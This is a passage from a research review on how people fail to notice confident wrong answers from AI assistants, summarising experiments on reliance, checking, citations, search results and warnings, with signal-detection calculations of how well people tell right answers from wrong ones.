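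Li and Aral also tested whether bad references lose this advantage. For seven of the questions, they prepared a second version of the answer, replacing one reference with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants shown references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more, but the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad links.

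The paper's conclusion that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken" needs some qualification. The altered answers still had valid references next to the bad one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every link is bad. The evidence is also much stronger for broken links than for irrelevant ones. The irrelevant group had only two questions, which makes the estimate so imprecise that an irrelevant link could have eliminated the whole gain in trust without the test detecting it.

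The two experiments show that links make people trust an answer slightly more, and that people seldom look closely enough to find out whether that trust is justified. If someone doesn't open a link, their added trust can't depend on what the page says. This matters because Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages often don't support the claims.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot that was sometimes wrong and found that participants seemed to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when they came with citations. Participants could click a highlighted claim to see the analysis behind it, without having to search a long web page for the relevant sentence.

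## Whether people notice a confident wrong answer

People can notice that an answer is wrong without opening a source, such as when the answer conflicts with something they know or sounds odd. Most experiments can't show how often this happens, because they record whether people used a wrong answer but not whether they doubted it.

### Suspicion, checking and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review from June, distinguishes suspicion, checking and reliance, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Suspicion, which the review calls skepticism, means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Checking means comparing the answer with at least one other source, and a person can do this without finding the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides. Accepting a wrong AI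 answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Suppose an assistant tells four people that they can take ten 200 mg ibuprofen tablets in 24 hours, when the limit without a prescription is six. Ana believes it. Ben has doubts but doesn't check the box. Carla looks it up, finds the prescription maximum of 3,200 mg and concludes that ten tablets must be fine. Dev never takes more than two tablets a day anyway. A study that recorded only whether people relied on the answer would count Dev as a success and the other three as failures. But Dev didn't notice the error, and the others needed different kinds of help. Ana needed a reason to doubt the answer, Ben needed an easier way to check it, and Carla needed help understanding what she found.

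Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies by what they examine. All 18 examine reliance, six examine checking, two examine suspicion, and none examines all three. The count for suspicion is generous, because one of the two studies recorded how often people disagreed with the AI and how good their decisions were, and suspicion has to be inferred from those results.

Reliance is easier to measure than checking or suspicion. A researcher can plant a wrong answer and see whether it turns up in what the person submits. To measure checking, the researcher needs software that tracks which pages people visit, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can't observe suspicion unless the person acts on it, and asking people whether they doubt an answer may cause them to doubt it.

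The review also found no study that compared different topics within one experiment, so nobody has shown whether people are more suspicious of an answer about medicine than of one about films.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven such questions.

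In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The chatbot group's figures include questions on which they never opened the chat.

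People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to see more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each question, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

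People followed a wrong answer from the chat 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments, so reports of this research give both 80% and 73%. Both figures count only the questions on which someone opened the chat and it was wrong. The pooled figure includes a group with 30 seconds per question and a group that earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had got it right. In the other pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer and either solved the question (19.7% of all pooled cases) or gave a wrong answer of their own (7.1%).

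Both figures cover only the wrong answers people saw. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

The chatbot also didn't necessarily cause the mistake when someone gave its wrong answer. Many people would have given that answer anyway, since people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, having it available lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If it affected only the people who opened the chat, it caused about 27 extra mistakes per 100 consultations, far fewer than the 80 in which people gave its wrong answer.

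Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they measured whether people relied on the answer, not how carefully they checked it, so someone who thought hard and still found the AI's answer convincing counts the same as someone who copied it at once.

### How well people told right answers from wrong ones

People followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones in the first experiment, so they distinguished between them a little. Signal detection theory measures how much by separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes.

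Suppose every answer gives the reader some feeling of plausibility, and the reader follows it if the feeling is strong enough. Right answers feel more plausible on average, but both kinds vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations:

*d′ = z(share of right answers followed) − z(share of wrong answers followed)*

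Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the first experiment, *d′* is z(0.927) − z(0.798) = 1.45 − 0.83, or about 0.6.

At a *d′* of zero, people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. At 0.6, someone who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is a weak ability, and these people were also very ready to follow what the chatbot told them.

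Making readers warier would not have helped much. With an even mix of right and wrong answers, they correctly followed or rejected an answer about 56% of the time. With the best possible threshold for accepting answers, but the same ability to tell right from wrong ones (a *d′* of 0.6), they would have reached only 62%, because stricter readers with that ability also reject many right answers.

The other two experiments show how much *d′* depends on the circumstances. These values come from the published rates for people who opened the chat:

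| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The 0.6 is the highest value for any group that worked without payment and feedback, so it may overstate people's ordinary ability. The difference between the two groups in the second experiment could be due to chance. Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect, but the same people received both, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

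These values are all approximate. They pool people who differ in how readily they follow advice, which tends to make *d′* look smaller than it is for a typical person. They also leave out people who chose not to consult the chatbot, some of whom may have been the most suspicious.

### When people stop admitting that they don't know

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested in July whether people decline to use an answer they can't judge. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that few web pages mention, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

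In Study 1b, 310 people answered the questions, and half of them could call up an AI answer for each one. The researchers had recorded these answers in advance, and all were wrong. Without the AI, 44% of responses amounted to "I don't know", compared with 3% with it.

Some of that fall may have little to do with judgment. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", and there was no penalty for a wrong answer. The AI gave people hurrying through the survey something to type in boxes they could otherwise have left empty.

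Study 2 deals with part of this problem by adding money. Half of its 812 participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they said they didn't know. Everyone also rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| Group | "I don't know" | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
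| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. People with the AI answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it.

The confidence ratings suggest that people with the AI kept answering because they badly misjudged their chances. They probably did care about the money, since someone who really had a 73% chance of being right should answer. People without the AI also answered too often, responding to 79% of the questions with an average confidence of 38.

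With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. But the money didn't significantly increase the share of "I don't know" responses, with or without the AI. According to the paper's abstract, confidence nearly doubled with AI access, but that fits only the groups with money at stake. In the other groups, confidence rose to about two and a half times its level without the AI.

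People without the AI said "I don't know" much less often in Study 2 than in Study 1b. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged guessing. When they dropped the rating in Study 3, the share of "I don't know" answers among people without AI or money at stake went back up to 32%, which seems to support their suspicion. The share with the AI was 2%.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% with no money at stake, and from 39% to 7% with money at stake. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI for help.

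### Confident wording in four languages

None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the answer. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They were bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per group, and did half of the task in English.

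The researchers also had GPT-4o answer thousands of exam questions in each language with a phrase expressing its confidence, and recorded how often its most confident answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on strong wording:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
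| The two rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers. Participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that listeners learn less from a hedge. A developer who tested cautious phrases only on English speakers would overestimate how much such phrases make Japanese readers more careful.

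People relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones. This may matter more in practice than the differences between languages, because models rarely express their confidence in words unless asked.

The participants never saw a wrong answer, so they couldn't have noticed one. The experiment measures their willingness to skip checking, which is a closer measure of suspicion than most studies use. The error rates come from models released in 2024 and are out of date, but people's reactions to the wording have probably changed less.

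### Doubting an answer and keeping it anyway

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people to see what they do while missing an error. Working with a chatbot, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, put 11 errors into the summary and offer 20 false travel details, such as incorrect admission prices.

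In the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the article and trip tasks, people who read the instructions carefully at the start tended to miss fewer errors. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its reply once and then ranked the items themselves.

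Nine people in the ranking task were suspicious of the chatbot's wrong answer, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot itself. They paused for a long time, then typed questions to it, and still relied on it heavily. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". A measure of reliance alone would miss this pattern.

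The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, whereas real assistants sometimes back down when a user objects. Real assistants also sometimes persist in a mistake, so the pattern is plausible outside the laboratory, but the experiment can't show how common it is.

The links between behavior and missed errors are correlations, and some are nearly automatic, since a person who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any errors in it. Participants also had 15 minutes for each task and were told to use the chatbot, which discouraged slow, independent work. Software sorted their actions into 154 groups, and the researchers drew the paper's five patterns mainly from 18 groups that went with clearly high or low reliance. They checked the groups against data they had held back, but with so many to choose from, some of the patterns may still be due to chance.

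Liu and colleagues did not ask people to think aloud during the tasks because, in pilot tests, unsupervised people stopped talking and supervised people found the work more demanding. The researchers relied instead on clicks and short written descriptions after each task to work out what people were thinking.

### Whether following the assistant is reasonable

The main objection to the experiments with planted errors is that the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than it normally is. If an assistant is nearly always right, following it without checking is usually sensible, and nobody had told the participants that this one made more errors.

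The experiments show that people didn't notice the AI's errors, but not that they were foolish to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person knew when they made it. Most participants had presumably used assistants that get simple facts right, and they received no feedback showing that this one didn't. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

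Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-performing system can be the best choice, and their results support this more than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone.

The second and third experiments gave similar results. People scored 5 to 7 points higher on average with access to the chatbot, except in the group with payment and feedback, where they did about equally well with and without it.

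In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot could be wrong on up to about 64% of these questions, or 25.2/(25.2 + 14.3), before access lowered average accuracy.

That calculation assumes that every mistake is equally bad and that the alternative to the chatbot is thinking through a puzzle unaided. Neither is true for the person with kidney disease, who has more to lose from a wrong dose and can read the box or ask a pharmacist instead of guessing.

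Even when deferring to an assistant is reasonable, it doesn't protect people from the errors that remain, which they may have no realistic way to notice. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and people follow its right and wrong answers at the rates from the first experiment. About 4.3% of the answers they follow would still be wrong, so their own judgment would have removed hardly any of the risk.

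The reader also need not take the blame for a wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

To test the objection properly, researchers would have to vary how often the assistant is wrong and see whether people adjust. The group with payment and feedback comes closest to such a test. People in that group followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers than the group without payment and feedback, and slightly more of its right ones. If they had merely lost trust in the chatbot, they would have followed fewer of both. Evidently they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which others weren't using. But they could work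 out the price of a ball by thinking harder, so the result may not hold for facts people have to look up, such as a voter registration deadline.

### Wrong answers about voting

Shortly before the US midterm elections, NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

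Combining this error rate with the 79.8% from Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of how many answers might be both wrong and followed:

*share wrong × share of wrong answers followed = 0.139 × 0.798 ≈ 0.11*

About 11% of answers would mislead someone in this sense. Rathi and colleagues combined error and reliance rates in the same way. The 11% estimate isn't valid, though, because it requires knowing how often voters follow these particular wrong answers. The reliance rate used here is how often people in a university laboratory gave the same wrong answer to a puzzle as a chatbot they had chosen to consult.

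The rate for voters could be higher or lower. Many of the people in the laboratory had their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. A voter who asks for a deadline usually has none, so a wrong date may raise even less suspicion. But voters may care more about the result, and they can look the date up on an official website or hear it from a neighbor.

The 13.9% figure is also an imperfect estimate of what voters see, because it combines chatbots with very different error rates, from about one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. The average for actual users depends on which chatbots they use. Someone who follows an outdated answer may also not be harmed, for example because they registered years ago.

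The definition of an error can matter more than any of this. In the same test, only 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Using that figure lowers the result from 11% to about 5%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) found problems in 29% of answers to general election questions in English. More than half of the answers with problems were merely incomplete or unclear, and 12% of all answers could meaningfully mislead someone.

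To replace the 80% with a real figure, researchers would have to show voters the chatbots' actual answers and then ask them when, where and how they planned to vote. Asking what the voters had looked up in the meantime would also let researchers distinguish those who checked the answer and missed the error from those who never checked.

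## What helps people catch errors

An aid that makes people warier of everything an assistant writes will stop them from following some wrong answers, but it will also make them reject some right ones. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a warning lowers the share of wrong answers people follow from 80% to 70% and the share of right ones from 93% to 88%. Out of 1,000 answers, people would reject 5 more wrong ones and about 48 more right ones. A good aid lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones, which raises *d′*, the measure of how well people tell the two apart.

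### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with a prepared response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included a paragraph of explanation, some included three links, some had both and some had neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's, with *d′* calculated from those rates:

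| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the values.

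Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases.

Links helped people catch errors without making them reject more right answers. Agreement with wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points, while agreement with right answers rose by 6 points, an increase that could be chance. People who had links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

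Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve average accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. With a good assistant, explanations would help people get more answers right overall, but people would catch fewer of its errors.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some people who opened a link and still answered wrong may not have found the relevant fact on the page.

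In a smaller study before the experiment, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources.

People can also catch an error when a response contradicts itself. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

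This is weaker evidence than the result for links. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the questions, and people may have found those three easier. Kim and colleagues also report that people relied less on contradictory explanations than on answers with no explanation, but agreement there was about 73%, and a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct answer.

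### Why links can raise trust and still help

The experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues measured how people rated answers, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. Links made people in those experiments trust answers slightly more, and bad links did little to undo the effect. Some of the links were broken, irrelevant or random by design, so opening them could not have settled whether the answer was true.

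Theta's links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted its wrong answers. The links were also the only outside check participants were supposed to use. The researchers measured which answer people chose, and that can change even if their opinion of the response improves.

In the same experiment, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Agreement with those answers fell by 10 points. The links made the answers look better supported, but some people used them to find out that the answers were wrong.

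Bad links would presumably have reassured people without correcting them. Kim and colleagues suspect this but didn't test it. Their result also may not hold when an assistant repeats an error from its source. For example, someone who opens the herbal seller's page to check whether they can double the dose will find the same error there.

### Search results next to the answer

Search results can help with errors of that kind because the assistant doesn't choose them to support its answer. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI-written answers. Three were genuine, three had a minor fabrication and three had a major one. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. In the answer with a minor fabrication, gum usually passes through you but can often cause a blockage that needs medical attention. In the answer with a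 major one, it wraps around your organs and makes you laugh uncontrollably.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a Google search, with a query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results. These are the average ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate):

| Group | Genuine answers | Minor inventions | Major inventions |
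|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Detection improved with search results. Both groups that had them rated the inventions as less accurate than the first group did, and neither rated the genuine answers lower. The average gap between genuine answers and minor inventions roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with the screenshots and 0.74 with people's own searches. But the average rating for minor inventions stayed above the middle of the scale.

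Like a quoted passage, the screenshots showed text from other pages to people who might never have opened a link. The group that searched had to do so, so its results show what a search can do for people but not how many would choose to search. Everyone was also there to judge accuracy, while someone who just wants to know about gum may not be looking for mistakes.

The conditions also favored searching. The questions came from a benchmark built around common false beliefs, and about 91% of the sets of search results contained a correct answer. When Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment with questions on which sources conflicted, visiting more websites made no detectable difference to accuracy.

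Nahar and colleagues suggest that fields such as healthcare and law might require people to run their own searches, although people who searched were no better at detecting invented answers than those who saw the screenshots. The searchers were more confident and rated genuine answers 0.17 points higher, a small benefit for the extra work.

Both groups with search results also rated the AI lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. Users might therefore like a company's product less if the company helped them find errors.

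### Four ways to display sources

In *Seeing to Think?* (January 2026), He and Liu tested whether the layout of sources matters. They had 372 people use a chatbot to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. They compared four layouts: a list of sources hidden behind a button, a list at the end of each reply, details that appeared when the person moved the mouse over a source's number, and details in a sidebar next to the text that cited them.

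People with the folded list opened sources 4.5 times on average and spent 69 seconds on them, compared with 1.2 times and 23 seconds for people who could hover to see a source's title and an extract. The folded-list group didn't necessarily check more, because people who could hover may have had less reason to open the page. The layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system.

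A language model also scored the essays for critical thinking. As the number of citations in the chatbot's replies rose, these scores improved more with the sidebar than with the folded list. The abstract describes the sidebar as the only layout that countered information overload in this way, but as citations increased, the combined score for using sources also improved significantly more with the hover layout than with the folded list.

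The researchers also didn't set how many citations each person saw. That number depended partly on how many questions the person asked, and people who ask more questions may also write better essays. With few citations, the sidebar did worse than the folded list. If the regression used raw counts, the sidebar's overall score would pass the folded list's at around 18 citations, or between about 14 and 24 given the rounding. The average person saw about 26, so the sidebar's estimated benefit for them was small.

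The layout also affected some ratings. For example, when there were few citations, people found the sidebar less useful than the folded list. But the researchers didn't plant errors or measure whether people caught those the chatbot made, so the study provides no evidence that any of the four layouts helps people catch errors. People also had to cite at least four sources to finish the task, and most users don't have that reason to look at sources.

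### General warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to add and can accompany any answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with two other aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again.

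The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. A second aid highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out. For the logic questions, these are the rates at which people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own:

| Aid | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | *d′* |
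|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

The disclaimer looks like the best of the three aids, and it was the only one that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. Highlighting uncertain words seems to have made people warier of all advice. They followed wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant.

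None of the aids significantly improved this ratio for the jars. The researchers tested it 12 times, once per aid on the logic questions and three times per aid on the jars, using different definitions of following advice. Only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was significant, at *p* = 0.04, and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. People also couldn't follow the disclaimer, because the researchers had asked them not to consult anything else, so at most it prompted them to think again.

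A more familiar warning, that ChatGPT can make mistakes, had no visible effect on medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Half of them also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

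The title overstates the results. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no clear error to catch. The students also rarely took the advice, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without the warning, so the warning could have halved or doubled them.

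A warning can also make people more skeptical of AI without making its false claims less influential. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a message designed to lower trust in AI-generated information before people read any. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Readers who know that AI makes mistakes still have to work out which claims are wrong.

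### Teaching people where a system fails

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in a more specific warning that tells people which kinds of questions an assistant tends to get wrong. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used software to find patterns in GPT-3.5's mistakes on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and taught people those patterns. Afterwards, people working with the model were no more accurate than before. In December 2025, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried to explain why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

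Stringham and colleagues first checked whether the model had weaknesses to teach people about, and found that it got at least a third of the questions wrong in every math subject they examined. But the software Mozannar and colleagues had used was poor at describing such weaknesses. When Stringham and colleagues compared its descriptions with known weak subjects, the average match score never exceeded 3.25 out of 5. Giving a model all the mistakes and asking what they had in common often worked better.

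The other problem was the measure, team accuracy, which is how many questions a person gets right with the AI's help. It improves only if people who avoid the AI can do better without it. Suppose a model gets 60% of statistics questions right, and a person who knows no statistics gets 25% right by guessing among four options. If that person learns that the model is weak at statistics and stops using it for those questions, their team accuracy falls by 35 percentage points, even though they have learned the lesson.

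Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns from the earlier study, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people made better predictions afterwards, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant.

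That is evidence of learning, but the design probably overstates the effect of the teaching. The study had no untaught group, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited after a pilot with paid online workers produced many careless or confused responses. They never saw the model's answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected a convincing wrong one.

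Teaching improved people's predictions in some subjects and worsened them in others. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary math, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where it fell, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the questions.

A list of weak subjects may also become less useful as models improve. On a set of school math problems, the researchers found five skills in which GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both counts exclude one skill that the researchers treated as an outlier. Someone who knew only about GPT-4o's one weak skill would have no warning about nearly nine-tenths of its errors, and the list would need updating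 for every new model.

Training in AI literacy doesn't fully protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and those given a version with planted errors did significantly worse. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

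Motivation may help as much as any of these aids. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback together raised *d′* from 0.3 to 1.2, but money at stake helped much less in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### Noticing an answer to the wrong question

Apart from the essay study and the ambiguous diagnoses, these experiments test whether people can deal with an answer or a system that is wrong. None tests whether people notice that a true answer has missed their need. Most of the aids would do little for the person with kidney disease who asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen. Search results for the same query would probably confirm the 1,200 mg figure, and highlighting would probably leave it unmarked because the model's confidence in it would be high. A list of subjects in which the model makes mistakes wouldn't help if the model reliably gets the dose right.

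People sometimes notice when an answer doesn't fit their question. Wen and colleagues collected queries from three researchers, who rewrote their queries whenever a report fell short of what they needed. But the researchers were working in their own fields, and the collection can't show how often they were satisfied with a report that had missed something important.

Some aids might make poor fit harder to notice. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or links, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 13% when it gave both. That drop is good when the question is complete and the answer is right. But when a question leaves something out, a follow-up may be the user's best chance to mention it, and an answer that looks complete gives them less reason to ask. The experiment used only complete questions, so it can't show whether this happens.

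The disclaimer in the LSAT experiment addressed fit by warning that the AI might not have complete information about the person's context. The kidney patient needs that warning, but the answer to a logic puzzle doesn't depend on personal context.

Researchers could test this directly by giving each participant a short description of a person with a sore back, which mentions the kidney disease among other details, and asking what that person should take. Some participants would see an answer that fits, and others would see the maximum dose, which is correct in general but unsuitable for this person. The researchers could then add a line saying that the dose is for adults with healthy kidneys and count how many people stop accepting the unsuitable answer. They would also need descriptions of people with healthy kidneys, to see whether the same line makes participants reject a dose that is safe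 for the person described.
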